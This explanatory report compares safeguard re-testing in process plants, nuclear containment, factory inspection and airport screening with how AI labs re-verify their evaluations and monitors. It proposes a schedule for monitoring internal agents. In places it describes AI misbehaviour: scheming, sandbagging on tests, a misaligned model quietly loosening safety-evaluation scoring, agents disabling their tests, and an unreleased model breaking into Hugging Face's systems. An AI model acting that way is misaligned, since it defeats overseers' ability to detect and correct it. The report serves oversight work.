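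The standards limit the average probability that a safeguard won't work when needed. Safety integrity level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and level 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. For a single device, this probability is roughly λT/2, the fraction of time the device is down in the earlier cost formula.

Suppose a valve develops a hidden failure once in 100 years on average. If the plant tests it every year, the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time and meets level 2. If the plant tests it every five years, the valve is out of action 2.5% of the time and meets only level 1. Lengthening the test interval therefore makes the safeguard less reliable, even if the equipment stays the same.

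This calculation assumes that the test detects every hidden failure. Suppose it detects only 90% of them, and the plant replaces the valve after 20 years. The failures it misses accumulate, and on average they alone disable the valve 1% of the time. Even monthly tests would then not be enough for level 2. The plant would need a better test, such as closing the valve instead of checking the electrical signal that should close it.

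IEC 61511 also requires operators to review the test interval periodically, based on past results and the condition of the equipment. The review can justify a longer or shorter interval.

### Fewer tests after good results

The containment around a nuclear reactor is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. A leak can go unnoticed in normal operation, so plants pump air into the containment and measure how much escapes. They also test its seals and valves separately.

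*Appendix J to Part 50*, the leak-testing rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets plants choose between two options. Option A sets fixed intervals between tests. Option B, which the NRC added in 1995, bases the intervals on past performance. The table compares the normal schedules.

| What the plant tests | Option A | Longest interval under Option B in 1995 | Longest interval later |
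|---|---|---|---|
| Whole containment | Three times in 10 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Seals and penetrations | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Isolation valves | 2 years | 5 years | 6¼ years |

Under a guideline that Butler (2007) submitted to the NRC on behalf of the nuclear industry, a plant earns longer intervals between tests by passing two in a row, usually at least two years apart. If a seal or valve fails a test, or the plant replaces it, the plant goes back to testing that part every 30 months until it passes twice in a row. If the containment as a whole fails a test, the plant must find the cause, pass a test before restarting and pass another within four years.

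This record is more informative than most because staff test seals and valves before repairing or adjusting them, so the results describe their condition when the plant was running. The plant also counts a part as failed once its leakage exceeds a limit, which is set low enough for staff to notice a seal getting worse before it stops working.

Even so, passing two tests proves very little, since a containment with a 78% chance of failing each test would still pass both about one time in 20. The main argument for longer intervals is that small leaks matter little. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (2003), most of the danger comes from accidents that break or bypass the containment, regardless of how much it ordinarily leaks. An earlier study found that the separate tests of seals and valves detected 99% of leaks. A member of an NRC advisory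 committee later recalled the argument as two good tests plus evidence that a slightly leakier containment added hardly any risk.

The tests are also expensive. The NRC estimated that testing a whole containment cost about $1.89 million, including replacement electricity while the reactor was shut down. Testing once a decade instead of three times would cut the total cost over the decade by two thirds.

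Testing less often can leave a leak undiscovered for longer. If only the whole-containment test could find the leak, going from three tests in ten years to one in 15 years would increase the average time before discovery from 20 months to seven and a half years. The NRC accepted that plants would probably find a damaged containment later than before, but expected visual inspections to limit the delay.

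Its 2003 conclusion that safety had not suffered was based on "very limited failure data". Most plants had adopted the new rules in 1996 and 1997, so few could have completed a ten-year interval under them by then.

Reviews of relaxed test schedules also need checking, and one of this review's other findings looks wrong. The NRC had forecast that less testing would reduce workers' radiation exposure by about 81 person-rem a year across the industry. It then reported that exposure had fallen from 202 to 122 rem per plant, and said this fall matched the forecast. But with about 100 reactors, the forecast amounted to less than one rem per plant, so the new schedule could explain only about a hundredth of the fall.

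Test intervals can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. In *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991), the NRC told plants how to lengthen other test intervals so they could refuel every two years. Plants had to confirm that past results did not contradict the case for the change, but they did not have to calculate its effect on each system. An NRC engineer later told the advisory committee that plants were asking to exceed even the 15-year limit by a few months, many without proper justification.

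### Rules for tightening and relaxing

Factories and their customers have used similar rules for decades. When a supplier delivers goods in batches, called lots, inspectors take a random sample from each lot and reject the lot if the sample contains too many defects. The US military standard MIL-STD-105 set out three levels of inspection, and civilian standards such as ISO 2859-1 use the same approach. These are the military standard's main rules for switching between levels:

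| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept ten lots in a row and find few defects, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot, or production becomes irregular |

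If a supplier stays on tightened inspection for too long, the customer stops inspecting until the supplier improves its process.

When a lot contains 1,000 items, the usual sample is 80 items under normal inspection and 32 under reduced inspection. If 2% of the items are defective, the larger sample will contain at least one defect about four times in five, and the smaller one about half the time. Reduced inspection is therefore noticeably less likely to find a defect, but it still produces new evidence from every lot. A manager who stopped sampling after ten good lots could not tell when to start again.

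The rules also make reduced inspection easier to lose than to earn, since a supplier needs ten good lots to qualify and can lose it after one bad lot. This works because inspectors can see defects in the sample. When a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, a month without reported problems doesn't show that it still works.

Testing a safeguard more often can also make it less reliable if the tests cause wear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require US nuclear plants to test each emergency diesel generator every 31 days, or every three days if it had failed four or more of its last 100 tests. But repeated fast starts damage a cold engine. In 1984, the NRC urged plants to reduce such starts, and in 1994 it let them drop the accelerated schedule.

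### Fixed or random dates?

A fixed schedule finds silent failures sooner than a random one with the same number of inspections. With an inspection every 12 months, a failure goes undetected for six months on average. If inspections happen at random, with the same chance every day and an average of one a year, a failure goes undetected for 12 months on average. After each inspection, there is also a 14% chance that the next one is more than two years away.

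Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz found that a regulator should inspect at random dates if it mainly wants to give a company an incentive to maintain quality. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because its uncertainty grows with the time since the last inspection. In their model, the company benefits from a reputation for quality, effort and chance both affect its future quality, and the regulator can discover the true quality only through costly inspections.

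A company that is inspected once a year can save money just after passing and improve before the next visit. If the chance of inspection is the same at every moment, the company can't safely wait to improve.

A shutdown valve works the same whether or not its test is announced, so a fixed test date suits it. But the crew that maintains it may respond to incentives, and the same inspection often covers both. An inspector could set a maximum interval between valve tests and make additional unannounced visits to check the crew's work.

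### Planted images at airports

Airport screeners seldom see a real bomb, so managers learn little from the daily record about how well screeners would detect one. Managers get a better measure from threat image projection, in which airports plant images of weapons among the scans of real bags. The machine notifies the screener that a flagged image was artificial or that they missed one, and it logs the result.

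The method could help in two ways, by measuring how well screeners detect threats and by making threats seem less rare. The best evidence for the second comes from *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new US screeners on simulated bags. Like the volunteers in Wolfe's earlier experiment, the screeners missed more threats when these were rare, appearing in at most 5% of bags. After a block of bags in which half contained threats, with feedback on every answer, they did better when threats became rare again. They had become more willing to call a bag suspicious, so some of the improvement may have come with more false alarms.

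This experiment supports short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. It provides weaker support for spreading a few planted images over a working day, because threats would still be rare. It also didn't last long enough to show when screeners would need another burst.

Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that managers measuring individual screeners should combine results over time and use a large, representative set of images. A screener who sees only a few planted images a week can score well or badly in a given month by luck, and a small set lets people memorise the pictures instead of learning to recognise weapons.

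Planted images also test only the person at the X-ray screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. American screeners were already working with planted images, but testing the whole checkpoint, including how well staff search passengers, requires sending someone through it.

Nuclear plants run blind tests of the laboratories that test their workers for drugs, sending them samples whose contents the plants already know. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed simplifying the requirements for these tests and ending the plants' annual audits of federally certified laboratories, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*. If both changes go ahead, plants will depend more on the laboratories' certification, so the remaining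 blind tests will matter more.

### When the test does the damage

Staff often have to disable a safeguard to test it, and they may fail to restore it afterwards. Two days before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, staff closed two valves to test the emergency water supply. When the main supply failed, the emergency pumps started, but the valves were closed and no water reached the steam generators. An operator discovered this after eight minutes. Staff may never have reopened the valves after the test, though the presidential commission on the accident could not establish this. The commission also concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome.

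After the accident, the NRC required plants to have procedures for verifying that staff had done such work correctly. The manufacturer of the Buncefield switch added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. The pin is more dependable than a verification procedure because it doesn't rely on a second person, who can forget to check a valve or sign for it without looking, as Bainbridge's operators could with their logs.

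Taking a safeguard out of service to test it adds risk even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose staff must switch off the shutdown valve's controls for four hours to test it. Monthly tests would leave the plant without that protection for 48 hours a year, or 0.55% of the time, while hidden failures would disable it for only about 0.04%. Yearly tests would cut the total time without protection slightly, from 0.59% to 0.55%, and would require far less work and give staff fewer chances to leave something switched off. A plant can avoid most of this risk by testing while the process is shut down, as nuclear plants do when they test a whole containment.

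### Stable equipment and known failures

Proof testing, performance-based test intervals and reduced inspection of a supplier's lots all rely on failure rates being stable enough for past results to predict future ones. Each has rules for when that stops being true. Replacing a containment seal cancels its good record, irregular production ends reduced inspection, and IEC 61511 generally requires new tests of any safety function affected by a change to its program. Slow or unnoticed changes are harder to handle because nobody knows when to apply the rules.

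Random inspections and planted images depend less on stability because they measure how people are performing now. But the images, like other planted tests, cover only known threats, and a proof test can reveal only the failures its designer knew how to look for. The engineers at Buncefield could test whether the alarm circuit worked, but the test did not cover where the lever ended up.

The nuclear industry relies partly on visual inspection to catch unexpected failures. A plant that leak-tests its whole containment only every 15 years must also examine the accessible surfaces, inside and out, before each test and during at least three other shutdowns between tests. Butler's guideline acknowledges that containments had deteriorated in a few cases, and that visual examinations and other inspections, rather than the leak test, had found the damage.

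## What re-checking do AI labs and laws now require?

The rules for AI labs deal mostly with the model and much less with the evaluations and monitors around it. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to test its containment as well as its reactor.

Suppose a lab uses 500 dangerous requests to measure whether its models will help someone make a weapon. It can retest by giving the same requests to a new model. Re-verification means checking that the evaluation itself still works, as OpenAI did when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

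Three of the main texts are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The others are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

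| Text | When retesting or reporting is due | Who does it | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, and when a model is significantly more capable or risky | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | Continual testing of some defences against misuse |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Before the release of a new frontier model | OpenAI, with an internal advisory group | Evidence before release that safeguards work |
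| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | At regular intervals and before outside release | Google DeepMind | None under the interval rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, then every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, usually with independent evaluators | An update when an evaluation loses its validity |
| SB 53 | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer | None specified |
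| RAISE Act | Much as in California | The developer | None specified |

Every fixed interval in the table applies to a model or a report, and none sets a deadline for checking that an evaluation or a monitor still works.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets these criteria.

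Each report has to give evaluation results and describe the safeguards, "along with discussion of their effectiveness". This is the closest the policy comes to requiring scheduled re-verification, but Anthropic could discuss a monitor's effectiveness without running a new test.

The policy is stricter about defences against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers, which screen requests and answers, at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. It also uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the defences, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Bounties allow the defences to be re-checked without a schedule, since someone can find a weakness on any day.

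Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic intends to use red-teaming and studies of the models' internal workings "to test our auditing methods". By then, the models may also be better at deceiving an auditor. Anthropic's policy does not prevent it from starting these tests earlier.

Anthropic's experts write its Risk Reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. The reports then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Both must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other labs' models already pose.

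Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should know how evaluations can mislead.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer would check whether a report appeared on time, but not whether the monitor it describes works. The auditors at Buncefield similarly checked that safety systems existed, but not whether they worked.

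### Why Anthropic doubled its test interval

Anthropic originally planned to evaluate its models thoroughly every three months. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months of improvements after a model's initial training. A test would come sooner if effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms, grew fourfold. The company said the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

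This reduced scrutiny, but a good reputation was not the stated reason. The argument has some merit because, as with the shutdown valve, a frequent test that misses some failures may protect people less than a thorough test done less often.

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year found problems with the company's evaluations, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late. More seriously, some evaluations did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting these techniques can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

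Anthropic found this weakness because it reviewed how the evaluations had been done, although the review was meant to check compliance with the policy. Repeating the same evaluations on a newer model would not have revealed the weakness. The policy's current version requires regular internal reviews of its implementation, but it sets no interval for them and does not mention the quality of evaluations.

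In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it wanted. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. This was a sensible response to an evaluation that was becoming less conclusive, and it came before any known failure.

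### OpenAI's rules are changing

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before release. If those capabilities are high enough, staff must also show an internal advisory group that the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance. Without one, it is hard to decide whether a monitor has passed.

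In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Two events prompted this, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

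OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The case shows that underestimating a model can lead a lab to leave it unmonitored, which gives labs another reason to re-verify their capability evaluations. It is poor evidence that people neglect a monitor they trust, since none was in place.

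OpenAI has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful behaviour. It also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. These rules do not ensure that the monitors work.

OpenAI kept using the old framework during the rewrite. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, used it to rate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework for them.

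OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and began monitoring the whole course of a task, then restored limited access. Because an incident prompted this re-checking, it won't find failures that go unnoticed.

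### What the laws add

The EU Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring re-verification. A company that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The company must update the report if it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a development that undermines the external validity of an evaluation, meaning how well the results apply outside the test. Evidence that a model recognises when it is being tested could qualify.

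However, this duty applies only once the company learns of the problem, and the Code sets no date for checking. The six-monthly updates might reveal problems, but a company can skip one if the model has not changed. This exception suits retesting better than re-verification, because a monitor can get worse as users find new ways around it, even if the model stays the same.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company judges whether its protections are adequate and how it uses outside assessors. Developers must also give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law does not require anyone to test a particular monitor or evaluation.

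California's SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework commits it to testing its monitor every month, the state can penalise the company for failing to do so. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and has the same weakness.

The law may not be able to enforce the promises in the labs' best-known policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. A commitment to re-verify a monitor would be easier to enforce if it appeared in these documents too.

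### What labs publish about their monitors

In the Claude Code trial, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, which is one of the clearest published figures for a lab's own safeguard. The trial was large enough to put the rate for commands of that kind between about 87% and 91%. But it does not show how often the check would stop a harmful command that looked routine, or whether the check would work as well with a later model.

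OpenAI has reported that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other behaviour. The comparison is useful because the employees' reports did not depend on the monitor. But even if employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had flagged them all, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 10% of similar incidents. The comparison also would not measure how often the monitor misses the kinds of misbehaviour that employees tend to overlook.

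OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system with several layers. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, and automated investigators follow up before people respond. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming.

These methods are good at finding different problems. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only those that someone or something noticed. Simulated attacks have the same strengths and limits as other planted tests. Audits of internal traffic can fill some of the gaps if they include unflagged sessions. Red-teaming can expose a serious weakness quickly, but it doesn't produce a detection rate for ordinary use, because testers look for weak points instead of taking a representative sample.

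A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it was measured on and when. OpenAI also aims for its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to Constantin. A monitor could meet this speed target for every case it detects and still miss most concerning activity.

Outsiders have begun to check these systems too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in a monitor that OpenAI was already using, and the company has since extended the monitor's coverage.

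In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a lab and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover all internal uses of AI and that they would detect an AI agent operating without authorisation. Testing these claims separately makes sense because a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reads, but reads only half of all sessions, will catch about 45% of harmful sessions, assuming that harm is spread evenly. The proposal's backers have announced a pilot with OpenAI, but no law or lab policy in the table requires this kind of evaluation.

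### Outside reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind measures its models against Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. Each evaluation has a lower alert threshold, which leaves a margin for progress between regular tests. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test won't reach the critical level either. The margin offers much less protection against a faulty evaluation, in which every model could score below the threshold. The rule requires the company to retest its models but not to re-check the evaluation.

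In 2025, Google DeepMind also published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Its evaluations suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of these abilities.

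Six outsiders each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the company for publishing its reasoning and evaluations, but found important gaps. The company had not defined severe harm or described the system that would surround the model. It also had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

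The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the company's own tests, but only weak support for what the company wanted to conclude, that the model lacked the tested abilities in actual use. The tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and in use the model might have tools, memory and other information that the tests did not provide. The company also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

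They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth, and gave as a counterexample the CrowdStrike outage, which caused well over $1 billion in losses although nobody was hiding anything. An accident is an imperfect model for deliberate sabotage, but this one shows that a single change can do enormous damage if it reaches enough machines before anyone notices.

The safety case also had no clear expiry date. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. Meanwhile, developers were trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, which would make the models more useful but could also invalidate the safety case. Barrett and colleagues wrote that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a process for reassessing it. They wanted the company to list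 events that would trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a sudden improvement in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.

These findings call for some caution because the reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias in its own favour. They judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They also had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist internally. Even so, the review is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in an evaluation's argument without access to the model.

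The review took about four person-months, and Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. A team of four working full time could do a similar amount of work in that time, but one expert reading in the evenings could not.

### A good record and less oversight

Barrett and colleagues also considered how a lab's safeguards might weaken over time. In one scenario, engineers first use an AI model for low-risk work such as writing software tests. It does well, so they give it more freedom and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the software, including the tools for evaluating and monitoring later models, and too few people understand those tools well enough to notice a fault. This could happen even if nobody makes a reckless decision and the model is not misaligned.

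A misaligned model could exploit the same trust by slightly loosening the scoring of a safety evaluation. A code reviewer might approve the change because it was small and the model's earlier code was good. The lab would then judge the next model by the weaker standard. The reviewers rated this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, but thought it was becoming more likely.

The reviewers called the gradual loss of oversight "highly plausible" if a lab lacks strong controls, because organisations in other hazardous industries have drifted in similar ways. This applies the claim about reputation to AI labs, where engineers would check a model less because of its good record. But it is a prediction, since the reviewers did not observe Google DeepMind's engineers at work and do not report a case in which a lab relaxed its checks for this reason. Testing it would require records of how thoroughly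 engineers reviewed the model's code as its reputation improved, and of how many planted faults they caught.

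## How should an AI lab schedule the re-verification of its trusted evaluations and monitors?

None of the main lab policies or laws sets a deadline for confirming that a monitor or an evaluation still works, so a lab that wants one has to choose it. The lab can combine fixed dates with events that cancel a good record, as nuclear plants do, and add planted tests like those at airports. It can't copy the nuclear industry's intervals, because a steel containment changes slowly, whereas a lab may replace a monitored model several times a year.

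### What belongs in the schedule

Each verification result needs a maximum age. Once a result passes that age, the lab treats the safeguard as unverified, and whatever depended on it stops or falls back to a stricter arrangement. This works better than a reminder when people are busy, because an expired result disrupts work and someone notices. Staff can ignore a reminder, which leaves the old result in force and the safeguard's reputation intact.

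The lab should also re-verify a safeguard after certain events, because changes break many working safeguards. CrowdStrike's template worked until an update used its last field. For an AI safeguard, the triggers should include a new model, a new version of the grader, an edited monitor prompt or threshold, a new exemption, new tools for the agents and a new use. The triggers should be mechanical, such as any change of version number, because staff who can decide whether a change is big enough to matter may rely on the safeguard's reputation.

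Between these checks, the lab should run planted tests at random times and read random samples of unflagged cases, since each can find failures that the other misses.

A named person who did not build the safeguard should own the schedule and have the authority to stop work when a result expires. The builder knows the safeguard best but is likely to test for failures that the design already handles. The schedule owner's budget should be separate from the budget of the team that runs the safeguard. U.S. Bank's managers, for example, stopped testing their alert caps while they were trying to employ fewer investigators.

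Finally, the lab should lengthen the interval between checks only on evidence that the safeguard did not itself produce, such as planted tests, random samples, employees' independent reports and outside reviews. A month without alerts from a monitor or a run of low scores on an evaluation isn't enough, because a broken safeguard could produce either. This rule prevents a loop in which each cut in checking seems to justify the next, but it requires the lab to keep gathering evidence about safeguards that may be excellent.

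### How quickly a date goes stale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

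| Time since the last check | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

The estimated doubling time changes little when people reanalyse the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Within that range, the time horizon would grow by a factor of eight to 13 in a year. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon would grow about fivefold in a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

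Longer time horizons probably mean that agent monitors must check longer sessions, in which an agent can spread a harmful plan over many harmless-looking steps. A monitor last tested on one-hour tasks may be checking three-hour tasks six months later. Its performance won't necessarily fall in proportion. For example, a filter that searches outgoing messages for passwords works the same way however long the session is.

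The trend may not apply to other skills either. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A lab therefore can't use METR's figure to decide when to re-verify a biology evaluation.

Even in software, benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures from inside two labs. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how much work AI will take over, but it is less reassuring about safeguards, because an agent that succeeds at a harmful task one time in five is still dangerous, even if it would be useless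 as an employee.

Capabilities also rise in steps when labs release models, which a smooth curve doesn't show. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That is a 2.4-fold rise, compared with the 1.6-fold rise that a 3.6-month doubling time would predict. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, by early March, Cotra considered her mid-January forecast for the end of the year much too conservative. A lab that had planned its checks around that forecast would have needed a new plan within two months. Labs should therefore run most checks when a new model is released and use the maximum age as a backstop.

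### Claims with an expiry date

People who write safety cases also have to decide when to re-check them, because the test results a case relies on go out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how developers should update a case after deployment as an open research question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* partly answers it by recommending that reviewers ask how long a case is valid and why, and that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

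A lab could write its test results in the same way. For example, it could report that on 1 March the monitor caught at least 90% of planted data thefts, in sessions of up to two hours, by agents running a particular model. The result would lapse on 30 May, or earlier if the agents changed models, sessions grew longer or an employee reported a theft that the monitor had missed. A result written only as "the monitor is 90% effective" would never expire, because it includes no date or conditions.

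The lab also needs a record of which decisions depend on which results. If a safety case relies on a monitor and two evaluations, it stays current only until one of those three results expires. The outside reviewers compiled a list of defeaters, specific reasons a step in the argument might fail. A lab could keep such a list for every safeguard and turn each entry into a trigger for re-verification or a planted test.

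### Testing the people who run the safeguard

A monitor can keep passing its tests while fewer and fewer people understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking whether a lab's staff understand the work they approve.

An auditor chooses a piece of research or engineering and studies its code and history before telling the team. The team is then called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they explain how the work functions, how it fails and why they made the main decisions. They can use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions. At least one person on the team must understand each important aspect, though nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour better than the field can. If the team fails, the lab pauses any release that depends on the work until the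 team fixes the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Each line now gets less attention, though not necessarily because reviewers became careless. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

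These audits suit monitors because AI may increasingly write the code and prompts they consist of. An auditor could ask the engineers which sessions the monitor skips, who can add an exemption, and what change would break the monitor. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest giving a team about two months to recover its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves, so an expert's departure should also trigger re-verification.

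Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier lab, and the grading depends heavily on the auditor's judgment. A team could explain its monitor perfectly without knowing that the monitor misses half the cases of some kind of harm. The audits would therefore supplement planted tests but not replace them.

### A schedule for a monitor of internal agents

This schedule is for the lab whose monitor reads 1,000,000 agent sessions a year and flags 2,000. It assumes four new agent models a year. The numbers in this schedule and the next are illustrative, and a real lab would adjust them to its own costs and failure rates.

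| Check | When | Amount | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old test cases | Weekly and after every change | All recorded cases, automatically | 50 |
| Live planted tests | At random, about every three days | 120 a year | 120 |
| Random unflagged sessions | Monthly | 250, or 1,000 when there is a new agent model | 510 |
| Full re-verification | With each new agent model, and within 90 days of the last | 400 new planted cases, a week of attacks by two people, a count of what the monitor reads, and a comprehension audit | 800 |
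| Outside check | Yearly | Two people for three weeks | 240 |

The total is 1,720 hours, a little less than one person's working year.

Replays show whether a change has broken something, because staff can look into any case the monitor used to catch and now misses. But replays feed recorded sessions straight to the monitor, so they would not reveal that it had stopped receiving real ones, much as Equifax's device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic. Live planted tests go through the whole system, including the people who respond. If the monitor stopped working, live tests would reveal it after three days on average, with a 4% chance of taking more than ten days.

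The 400 new cases cover four kinds of harm, with 100 of each, and the monitor passes if it misses at most four of each kind. A monitor that catches 90% of a given kind has a 2.4% chance of passing that part, and one that catches 98% has a 95% chance. Staff must fix the number of cases and the pass mark in advance. If they allowed three attempts with new cases each time, the weaker monitor's chance of passing that part would rise to about 7%.

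The random samples are less powerful. If agents quietly disabled their tests in 600 sessions a year, a sample of 1,000 sessions would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and the 6,000 sessions sampled over the year would have a 97% chance. The 510 hours include time for readers to judge ten known harmful sessions hidden in each month's sample, which measures how many harmful sessions the readers miss.

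The lab should decide beforehand what each failure will stop:

- If a changed monitor fails its replays, the lab keeps the old version.
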